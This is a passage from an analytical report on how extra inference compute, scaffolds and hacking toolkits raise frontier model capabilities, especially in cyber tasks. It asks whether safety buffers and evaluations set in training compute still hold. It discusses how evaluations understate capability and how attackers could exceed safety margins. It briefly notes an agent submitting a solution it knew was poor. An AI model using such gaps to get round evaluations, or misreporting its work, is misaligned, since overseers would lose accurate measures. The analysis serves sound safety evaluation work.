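The range was far wider for tasks where answers are easy to check and many attempts can run in parallel. Using 100,000 to a million times more inference compute on these tasks could replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics, though they thought hacking and chip design might be similar. They had low confidence in the upper end because it came from extending a curve to twice the range of the data, and because more samples had stopped helping on an easier set of math problems.

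A millionfold increase is feasible in some cases because a single answer takes very little compute. By their figures, training GPT-3 took about as much compute as generating a trillion tokens. A million answers of a thousand tokens each would total a billion tokens, or about 0.1 per cent of the training compute. A company could not do this for every customer, but it could easily do it for one important problem.

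In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared a smaller model given extra inference compute with a model about 14 times its size. The larger model needs 14 times as much compute to train and to write each token. The researchers gave both models the same total compute, so the smaller one could use what it saved in training for inference. The amount of extra inference depends on how much the model will be used. If it will write only 0.16 tokens for every token in its training data, the smaller model can use about 258 times its usual inference compute. If it will write 22, it can use only about 16 times. The smaller model with extra inference often did better on easy and medium questions, or with light use. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little and the larger model was better.

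The relevant case for misuse is light use. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that a person who wants help with a few tasks, such as acquiring a biological weapon, does not care what it would cost to run the model for millions of people. When more inference improves performance, more models can meet such a person's needs.

Data from recent models fit the 2023 estimate fairly well. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published scores by training compute and by the number of tokens used, and estimated that reducing training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times more inference (1.4 orders of magnitude). However, the token counts behind that figure, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of about 14. Both factors are within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for most language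 tasks. They imply that ten times more inference is equivalent to about five to seven times more training, which is close to Anthropic's 6x buffer.

Ruiloba Portilla found that extra tokens had diminishing returns in every half-year period studied and eventually stopped helping. Models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. But on most benchmarks, the number of tokens at which gains stop has risen over time. The gain from each extra token also varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI released two open models of different sizes on the same day. The larger one gained five times as much per extra token as the smaller one on a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller one gained more on a different benchmark.

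None of these figures is fixed, since developers can train a model with search in mind. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calculates the best way to divide a compute budget between training a model and sampling from it repeatedly. It finds that training a smaller model on far more text than the usual recipe recommends works best, because each sample then takes less compute. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ considerably in how well they perform with the same inference budget.

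Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that models use more compute partly because they now take on larger jobs, which would also have cost more to give to a human. Rising inference bills therefore don't by themselves show that developers are substituting inference for training. Only a rise in compute relative to the human cost of the same job counts as inference scaling in the sense relevant to the exchange rate between the two.

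### Training on the results of search

Developers can train the gains from search into a model's weights. A developer can run a model with a lot of inference, use a verifier to select the successful attempts, and fine-tune the model on them. The new version is more likely to succeed on its first attempt at tasks where the old one needed dozens of attempts. The developer can then run the same search with the improved model, which will solve some problems that were previously out of reach, and repeat the process.

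Davidson and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Haluptzok and colleagues in which language models wrote programming puzzles and proposed solutions. A Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on those that worked. This took about 0.04 per cent of the original training compute, and it improved the smallest model more than switching to one with 22 times the training compute would have. In a related test, a small model learned from solutions written by a larger one. Its score rose from 7.5 per cent to 21.5 per cent with unchecked solutions, but to 38.2 per cent when the interpreter had removed the wrong ones.

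When an interpreter can't check the answers, other methods can partly replace it. In 2022, Huang and colleagues improved a model's question answering by training it on its own answers, using agreement among several attempts as the test of quality. Agreement is a weaker signal than an interpreter's check, because several attempts can produce the same wrong answer.

In 2024, Snell and colleagues described feeding the results of search back into the model as future work. It may have become standard practice soon afterwards. Ord cites reports that OpenAI trained o3 partly on data from many runs of o1, and describes a possible loop in which each model, using a lot of inference, produces the training data for a better one. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by a similar method. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe such a loop in public data but thought the conditions for it were in place,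 because the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of about 73 a year. Epoch AI gives a much more cautious estimate, that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year, and attributes the fall partly to training smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones.

Training can also replace some scaffolding. Many systems in which several copies of a model work together began as elaborate prompts. In August 2025, in an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Denain predicted that this was unlikely to last and that developers would train agents to cooperate. If they do, a model will be able to do with a simple scaffold what once required a carefully written one.

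The loop needs some successes to learn from, so it cannot start on a task that the model never gets right, and it works best where answers are easy to check. A small model may also be unable to absorb everything that a search can find. Within those limits, the loop lets a model do with little inference compute what previously took much more. Anyone who obtains the new weights gets this benefit without needing the verifier or repeating the search, and a fine-tuning run that uses 0.04 per cent of the training compute adds almost nothing to a count of that compute.

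## How large are the gains on tests of dangerous capability?

In tests of hacking skill, a larger token budget can let the same model handle tasks several times as long. In software engineering, the gains are large at first and then shrink, and on medical questions a longer attempt barely helps. Elaborate scaffolds added little to recent models in METR's comparisons, but a toolkit built for hacking let one model complete an attack it could not begin without it.

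People often conflate the claim that clever scaffolds matter with the claim that more inference compute matters. An experiment can separate the two effects only by changing one factor while holding the other fixed. Most of the cyber studies keep a simple scaffold and vary the inference compute, while METR's main comparison varies the scaffold and keeps the compute budget the same.

### Cyber tasks at larger budgets

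Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a system or take a program apart to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Each exercise has a reliable verifier, because finding the flag proves that the solver succeeded.

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, published results from runs much longer than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps of the agent's loop). Older models gained a little from the larger budgets. Models released in November 2025 gained more, and could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same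 amount. The agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after more than 10 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as unsolved.

These runs were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's most expensive challenges approached $100 per run. In 2023 Anthropic had allowed roughly $1,000 per attempt in its autonomy tests, many times the cost of any of these runs. The expense comes from repeating them over many tasks. AISI cautioned that it had enough runs to show the trend but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

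*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes AISI's data on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. The data cover ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with five attempts per task and the same 50-million-token limit. All ten models were still improving at the limit, but the bar for this was low. A model counted as improving if it gained at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling.

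AISI's *More compute, more capability* also describes results on a much longer exercise, The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Five models had five attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Three were still improving at the end. The other two had levelled off, the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at a low level and the newest, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with most of the steps done. No model completed the whole attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. In a later round of ten attempts each, Mythos Preview completed it six times and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three times. The simulated network had no active defenses, and the agents started with a foothold inside it.

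### The effect on time horizons

AISI also summarizes a model's cyber ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the horizon of the strongest models from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. AISI had earlier found that horizons measured with the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. At that rate, new releases would take about a year to produce a gain of this size.

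The token budget also affects how fast capability appears to grow, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Among models from the past year, the trend in horizons is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, they would double about every three months at the larger one.

AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and older models would have failed most of those even without the limit.

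The 14-hour estimate is very uncertain. It lies beyond the data, since the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were so high that horizons could not be calculated.

The 2-hour figure does not describe every leading model either. Under the small limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so a larger budget could not improve its score. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt under the limit, and the sixth on every attempt without the limit. This is clear evidence that a larger budget can change a fixed model's result, but it comes from a single task.

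The usual way of drawing these curves may also exaggerate the gain. AISI and McFadyen and colleagues both let a model run with a large budget, note how many tokens it had used when it succeeded, and count it as having failed at any budget smaller than that. A model that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might work faster or submit a guess before they ran out. METR (2026) says agents short of tokens are liable to "panic" and submit many solutions right at the end. The true score at a small budget could therefore be higher than the curve suggests, which would make the gain from a larger budget smaller.

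### Cyber tests where more tokens bought little

Some cyber tests have shown almost no benefit from larger token budgets. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports tests of an unnamed "Model E" on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, with budgets of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens. The larger budget made a negligible difference to the model's success rate, even though the model ran out of tokens on about 81 per cent of the tasks it failed. On an easier benchmark, most successes came well within 2.5 million tokens, and they became much less frequent after the first 150,000.

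This result is compatible with AISI's. A weak model can use up any budget on unproductive work, so running out of tokens does not show that more would have helped. The only way to find out is to raise the budget. A test that stops at 5 million tokens also cannot detect successes like those AISI saw between 10 and 50 million.

Larger budgets may help less with defensive work than with attack. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared results on Cybench with results on BOTS v1, a test of the work a company's security team does to investigate an intrusion. Success on Cybench rose with both money and tokens, though unevenly. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at a lower cost than some competitors, and larger budgets and more tool use brought no meaningful improvement.

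A likely reason is that an attacker finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, while an investigator may never learn that a conclusion was wrong. AISI similarly explains its results across several fields by saying that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack. If this holds generally, larger budgets will tend to favor attackers over defenders, but one comparison of two benchmarks is weak evidence.

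### Specialist tools and general scaffolds

The largest gain from scaffolding comes from Incalmo, a hacking toolkit that turns whole stages of an attack into single commands. Anthropic tested two of its models on a simulation of the 2017 data breach at Equifax, a credit bureau. Claude Sonnet 3.5 misjudged its situation and stopped before finding a target when it had a command line and a standard collection of security software. With Incalmo, it completed the attack and copied data from 48 databases.

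The newer Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack without Incalmo, but only in two of five attempts. On five of the nine simulated networks Anthropic used, it still could not make meaningful progress without the toolkit. Training had therefore replaced some of what the toolkit provided, but far from all of it.

Incalmo's developers had written much of the necessary expertise into the toolkit, so the model only had to decide what to do next. Part of the gain therefore came from human skill. If evaluators working under a safety framework give a model only general-purpose tools, they may underestimate what it could do for a group that has already built specialized ones.

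General-purpose scaffolds differ mostly in how they organize a model's work, and the evidence on them points the other way. In February 2026 METR checked whether its usual scaffolds held models back compared with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. The companies had put much more work into these agents and optimized them for their own models.

METR's own two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, were simpler. In ReAct, the model takes an action, gets the result and repeats. Triframe adds a small search at each step. One copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals, then the scaffold carries out the best one. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code with 8 million tokens per attempt, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex with 16 million.

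Neither commercial agent was significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data (bootstrapping) to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, so neither was clearly ahead. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent, so it was, if anything, worse. Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements either.

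These results rule out a very large advantage, but may not rule out a moderate one. METR's time horizons, which use a 50 per cent success rate, are imprecise. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a best estimate of 162 minutes and a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty, but not all.

Claude Code and Codex also worked alone in METR's tests, whereas people usually check on them as they work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thought that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agents not to give up early, might improve both moderately. It also tested GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI trained for Codex, but doubted that the Codex version would more than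 double the horizon.

Older models gained much more from elaborate scaffolds than recent ones, as GPT-3.5 did from the LATS agent in the 2023 survey. Recent models have been trained to use tools and correct their own mistakes, so a scaffold that prompts them to do these things adds less. The choice of scaffold can still matter for a particular model. In METR's preliminary data, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

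Large budgets also depend on at least one feature of the scaffold, context compaction. McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold summarized earlier work whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, and AISI and Irregular used similar methods in their cyber tests. Without compaction, an agent could not have used 50 million tokens in a single attempt. AISI could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model, but newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold.

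### Software engineering

In its study, METR also tested the effect of a larger token budget. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving at 8 million tokens, so METR ran it again with 32 million, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed. This is the clearest null result for larger inference budgets on autonomy tasks, and it contrasts sharply with the cyber results at similar budgets.

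The test suite may partly explain the limited gain from extra tokens. METR (2026) acknowledged that the suite had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do. When a model has already solved most of the tasks it can, and its remaining failures are not caused by a lack of tokens, extra tokens can raise its score only slightly.

McFadyen and colleagues tested how budget affects performance on software and other subjects under more uniform conditions. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in a single ReAct-style scaffold. Each model made ten attempts per task, five with feedback on whether each answer was right and five without. The table compares results at the upper end of other evaluators' typical budgets with results at the study's largest budget. The column for a tenfold increase makes the gains comparable by assuming that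 multiplying the budget by a given factor always adds the same amount.

| Test | Tasks | Budgets compared (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Implied gain per tenfold increase | At the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | About 9 | All six models still improving |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | About 1 | Mixed |
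| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | About 12 | Most newer models still improving |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | About 6 | Mostly level |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | About 0.1 | All six models level |

McFadyen and colleagues concluded that scores on the two software tests have little room to improve beyond typical token budgets. That is true of SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on TerminalBench is small mainly because the budget rose by only 37 per cent, from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, not far behind the gain in mathematics.

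AISI's summary of this research appears to contradict these results because it uses a different starting point. It reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the same two software tests from 1 million to 10 million tokens, but most of that gain comes before the upper end of the typical range. The benefit of a larger budget on software tests therefore depends on how many tokens the evaluator already allowed, which published evaluations often omit. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources for the five benchmarks in the table, and 42 did not give a token limit.

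They also compared two ways to use a fixed token budget: a single long attempt, or ten attempts with a tenth of the tokens each, counting the task as solved if any of them succeeds. At the full budget, using ten short attempts instead of one long one raised the average success rate from 65.7 to 72.0 per cent on TerminalBench and from 67.3 to 70.1 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller budgets the single long attempt did better, because each short attempt ended before it made much progress. Ten attempts began to do better at a total of between 5 and 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, and between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

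The advantage of splitting the budget was smaller for newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more of TerminalBench with one long attempt than with ten short ones. The formula for repeated sampling assumes a fixed chance of success per attempt, but shortening the attempts lowers that chance. Anthropic's ten attempts in 2023 avoided this problem because each had its own budget.

A model can also submit several answers during one attempt. Counting the best of these answers instead of the first raised the average score by 10.4 points on TerminalBench and 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was 16.0 points when the model was told whether its answers were right, and still 12.7 when it was not. But the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On most of the tests, a user who took the last answer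 would see a smaller gain. SWE-Bench Pro was an exception, because models that reached a correct answer there tended to keep it.

### Defended networks, biology and AI research

There is strong evidence that larger budgets matter for cyber on self-contained exercises and weakly defended networks. The newest results on a well-defended network compare models rather than budgets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

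In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A new model can succeed consistently where an earlier one consistently failed, at a price many attackers could afford. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded with a larger budget or a specialist toolkit.

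None of these studies tested whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. HealthBench is the closest, and its flat curve is some evidence that longer attempts add little when a model must answer from knowledge without feedback. But splitting the budget into short attempts helped more on HealthBench than on any of the other tests. With ten attempts, the share of conversations in which a model gave at least one above-average answer rose from 50 to 78 per cent.

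The researchers used a scoring guide written by physicians to find that answer. Scores fell sharply when they graded the first or last answer instead, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A novice asking about pathogens would have no such guide, although an expert might recognize the good answer without one.

HealthBench also gave the models no tools. The frameworks' biology thresholds cover more than conversation, and OpenAI's Critical level in 2023 included a model connected to laboratory equipment. Results from medical conversations cannot show how much a chat model differs from an agent that can search databases and run design software. The difference might be as large as it was for Sonnet 3.5 with and without Incalmo, or as small as it was for Opus 4.5 in two coding scaffolds.

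The evidence on AI research is indirect. METR designed its original suite to cover research skills as well as software engineering, and included RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. But each time horizon combines all the tasks, so METR's null results do not show how much a scaffold or a larger budget would help with research alone.

Research projects also last much longer than most of METR's tasks, and long projects can benefit from far larger token budgets. AISI cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. A billion tokens is about 30 times the largest budget METR gave Opus 4.5, so a level curve at 32 million tokens on shorter tasks is weak evidence about projects of this length.

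## Does a safety margin measured in training compute still hold?

Anthropic's 6x buffer holds up fairly well for a model that the company keeps on its own servers and retests every few months, because the buffer only has to cover improvements that people find between tests. It holds up badly once someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. The buffer then has to cover every improvement that anyone finds later, and a single post-training enhancement can be worth more than a 6x increase in training compute. Anthropic has since dropped the numerical buffer, but the same reasoning applies to any margin that a developer fixes when it tests a model.

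### The arithmetic of the 6x buffer

Let D be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. If the alarm is set at D/6 and tests are run after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model that falls just short of the alarm at one test can reach almost 4 × D/6, or two thirds of D, before the next. That leaves the safety margin of 1.5 times mentioned earlier.

If training stops at that point and the model goes on sale, only this 1.5x remains to cover better scaffolds, prompts and search. More generally, suppose training has multiplied effective compute by g since the last test, and enhancements discovered since then are equivalent to multiplying it again by e. A model that was just below the alarm at that test stays below the dangerous level only if g × e is less than 6.

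The table applies this to three possible gains. In the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, most enhancements were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute, and some more than 20x. The 2x row is a more cautious assumption.

| Gain discovered after the test | Model with a 1.5x margin | Model with a 6x margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | Past the dangerous level by 1.3x | 3x left |
| 5x | Past it by 3.3x | 1.2x left |
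| 20x | Past it by 13x | Past it by 3.3x |

To allow for a 5x gain on top of a fourfold increase in training compute, Anthropic would have needed a 20x buffer. A 20x gain would have required an 80x buffer. The drawback of a larger buffer is that safeguards are due sooner. If compute grows eightfold a year, as Amodei said in 2023, a 6x buffer triggers a warning about 10 months before models reach the dangerous level, a 20x buffer about 17 months before, and an 80x buffer about 25 months before.

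Anthropic's 2023 rules also discouraged a safety buffer larger than 6x in training compute. If a model reached a test's warning threshold while it was still further than that from being dangerous, Anthropic would call the test "overly conservative" and write a new one before training continued.

Anthropic implemented the buffer by setting the pass mark for its autonomy tests at half the tasks. It gave no measurement of how much more training would take a model from passing half the tasks to being dangerous, so the real margin could have been much smaller or larger than 6x.

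### Gains that the tests already include

Evaluators who use a good scaffold have already measured much of the capability that scaffolding can add. The survey's figure for step-by-step reasoning, for example, compares a model that reasons this way with one that answers immediately. Anthropic told its evaluators to use the best techniques they knew, so only improvements on those techniques reduce the margin.

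Such improvements are often smaller. Davidson and colleagues suspected that some techniques, such as submitting the most common of many answers, give only a one-time gain, because there may not be a much better way to choose an answer. METR's comparisons also suggest this, since Claude Code and Codex did no better than METR's own simpler scaffolds.

But an improvement on a good technique can still be large. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues took a verifier for math solutions, which was already an enhancement, and retrained it on human judgments of each reasoning step instead of only on whether the final answer was right. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this improved performance as much as using about 8 times the training compute would have. It added almost nothing to the cost of training and nothing to the cost of inference, though people had to label 800,000 steps. This is a single result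 on a math benchmark, but a gain of that size in a dangerous capability would exceed a 6x buffer even if the evaluators had tested with the earlier verifier.

Anthropic did not think its own elicitation was close to complete. When it tested Claude 3 Opus in 2024, its teams informally guessed how likely the model was to reach the warning level with three more months of elicitation and no further pretraining. Their guesses were roughly 30 per cent for autonomy, 30 per cent for at least one of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, and 5 per cent for cyber. Someone involved later said that the guesses partly reflected uncertainty about which tests Anthropic would be using by then. The warning level was also well below the dangerous one, so these were not estimates of the chance that the model would become dangerous.

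### What a test every three months can catch

Regular retesting is the best argument for the 2023 buffer. A model released at two thirds of the dangerous level would set off the alarm at its next quarterly test, so the 1.5x margin would need to last at most three months. A model that stays below the alarm when evaluators use the latest techniques has the full 6x margin again.

At a steady rate, enhancements would have to improve by more than about 5x per year (1.5⁴) to use up a 1.5x margin within three months, and by about 1,300x per year (6⁴) to use up a 6x margin. Davidson and colleagues suggested measuring how fast the best enhancements improve, partly to help developers set their buffers.

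Progress is uneven, however. A new technique can bring several years' worth of average improvement at once, and evaluators will catch the gain in a quarterly test only if they know about the technique.

Developers also have to test the right models. Anthropic said in 2024 that it retested its most capable model every three months. Suppose one model stays just below the alarm level and its successor reaches it. The successor gets stronger safeguards and the quarterly tests, while the older model can stay on sale with weaker safeguards and no scheduled test, although a small gain would now bring it to the alarm level. A developer can avoid this by retesting every model it still offers.

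### Narrow gains and diminishing returns

Many enhancements help with only one kind of task, and their gains probably don't multiply. But capability thresholds apply to particular abilities. If a toolkit improves hacking as much as a 20x increase in training compute would, it uses up the whole safety margin for cyber capabilities, even if it improves nothing else.

A technique developed for a harmless task may also work on a dangerous one. Davidson and colleagues point out that someone could train a verifier on instructions for biological experiments, as researchers had done for math solutions. They also cite a 2023 project that connected an AI system to robotic hardware for synthesizing chemicals. If the safety margin is only 1.5x, one modest gain is enough to use it up, so it hardly matters whether gains multiply.

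Ord cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute, though the gains often stop after a few orders of magnitude. If that rate is constant until the gains stop, an attacker could use up a 1.5x margin with 1.5 to 2.3 times the evaluators' inference compute. Using up a 6x margin would take 6 to 43 times as much. AISI's increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a factor of 20, is within that range.

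On these figures, the gains from extra inference usually level off too late to protect the safety margin. A hundredfold increase in inference would be worth 9 to 100 times more training, which exceeds the 6x margin. The margin is much safer for tasks where extra inference helps little from the start, such as the medical conversations that McFadyen and colleagues tested.

### Who can pay for the extra inference

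A user has to pay for inference on every task. If a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given level of ability, the same chips can run only 1 per cent as many copies at that level. Ord argues that this makes stolen weights less valuable, because the thief still has to pay to run them. A criminal group that wanted to run thousands of frauds at a small profit each might find the cost too high.

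Cost is a much weaker obstacle when an attacker needs only one success. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested it on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack described earlier. According to NIST, the US standards agency, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. But Forkast reports that K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

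If K3's true success rate is 10 per cent, 22 attempts would give it a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The Decoder lists K3's price as $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 for text the service has already stored. If nearly all the tokens are input, 22 attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost between about $700 and $7,000. But the 10 per cent figure comes from only one success in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be under 1 per cent or over 40 per cent.

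The simulated network had no defenders. On a real network, a failed attempt could alert them, so an attacker might not get 22 attempts. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer doesn't face that risk and can make as many attempts as their budget allows.

Falling prices make more attempts affordable. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a search that costs $100,000 today would cost $1,000 to $4,000 in two years. Part of that fall comes from newer and smaller models, so the cost of running one fixed set of weights falls more slowly. The best models are not necessarily getting cheaper. The Decoder reports that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task on a standard set of tests, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04, while the older DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04. A high inference cost can delay misuse, but a developer can't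 count on the cost staying high for as long as the weights exist.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic's 2023 plan for a model that proved more capable than its tests had shown depended on the company controlling the weights. It could stop selling access to new customers or add safeguards. If a model passed the dangerous level during training, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its leaders would decide whether to delete them. None of these measures affects a copy on someone else's computer, so although a later test might still reveal the danger, the developer could no longer withdraw the model.

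The 6x margin is then enough only if all later gains in the dangerous capability, taken together, stay below 6x for as long as the model is useful to an attacker. That may be true of a task that depends mainly on memorized knowledge, but it is unlikely for hacking, where attackers can check their own results and specialist toolkits have already made a large difference.

Anthropic anticipated part of this problem in 2023, when it warned that an ASL-3 model might be unable to pass its misuse tests if the weights were public, because users could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Once the weights are public, the developer also can no longer monitor use or close accounts. The remaining option is to build the safeguard into the weights by limiting what the model learns.

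Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 with a plan to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with substantially more post-training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with this training, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

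Moonshot then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the material left in solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the filtered version solved 81.0 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the earlier K3's score as 33.3 per cent. Removing the material therefore reversed only about a sixth of the increase since K3.

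A few more attempts could make up for the removal. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, each attempt by the filtered model would have about a 42 per cent chance of success. With five attempts it would solve about 94 per cent of the tasks, more than the unfiltered version solved with three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the filtered model would probably need more attempts than this, and some tasks might stay out of reach. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the model on the missing material.

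Scaffolds built by other companies can add to the model's abilities too. Maier notes that Moonshot ran most of its published benchmarks for K3.1 Pro inside Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. Anyone who downloads the weights will be able to run the model in next year's best scaffold, and Moonshot won't be able to stop them.

Removing the material still has an advantage over training a model to refuse. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in the government tests, and users can quickly remove refusals from an open model. Teaching a model a skill it never learned is harder than recovering one it was trained to withhold, though Moonshot's results show that a model can pick up much of the skill from ordinary coding.

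AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the overall frontier of cyber capability. Moonshot did not argue that K3.1 Pro was below some dangerous level. It said the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review.

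This margin is relative to other models and is a reasonable measure of how much one release adds to the risk. But a closed model's developer can monitor its users and cut them off, so a slightly weaker open model may still give an attacker something new. The comparison with other open models is more favorable to Moonshot. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open model that attackers could already use, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. The filtered K3.1 Pro was weaker than that, though the unfiltered version would have been stronger.

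## How can a test bound a capability that depends on how much is spent?

A test can show that a model is dangerous, but it cannot prove that the model is safe at every level of spending. Evaluators can only estimate the most that a particular kind of attacker could get out of the model with a given budget over a given period. These estimates are usable for repeated attempts at one task, but much weaker for long tasks and for scaffolds that nobody has built yet.

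### Why a failed test proves so little

A failed test shows only that the model did not do the task in the set-up the evaluators tried, so a test score is a lower bound on capability. A framework needs an upper bound, because a developer that releases a model without stronger safeguards is assuming that no set-up available to an attacker would take the model past the capability threshold.

An agent's score can depend heavily on how much time it gets. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can write useful training tasks for another model. An agent running Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes. Its tasks had to be the right difficulty for the other model, and it could check this only by running that model on a draft, then adjust the tasks. Even the higher score is a lower bound on what the agent can do, since nobody tried a longer limit.

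Evaluators can also miss a capability by chance. Suppose they make ten attempts at a task and all of them fail. A model that succeeds 26 per cent of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so at the usual 95 per cent confidence the evaluators can rule out only success rates above 26 per cent. If the model's true rate were 26 per cent, an attacker who also made ten attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

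A useful bound requires many more failures than the number of attempts an attacker can make. To be 95 per cent confident that an attacker with k attempts has less than a 10 per cent chance of success, evaluators need about 28 times k failures in a row (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4). For an attacker who can make 100 attempts, that means more than 2,800 failures on a single task. The result holds only for the scaffold the evaluators used.

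### Choosing an attacker and a budget

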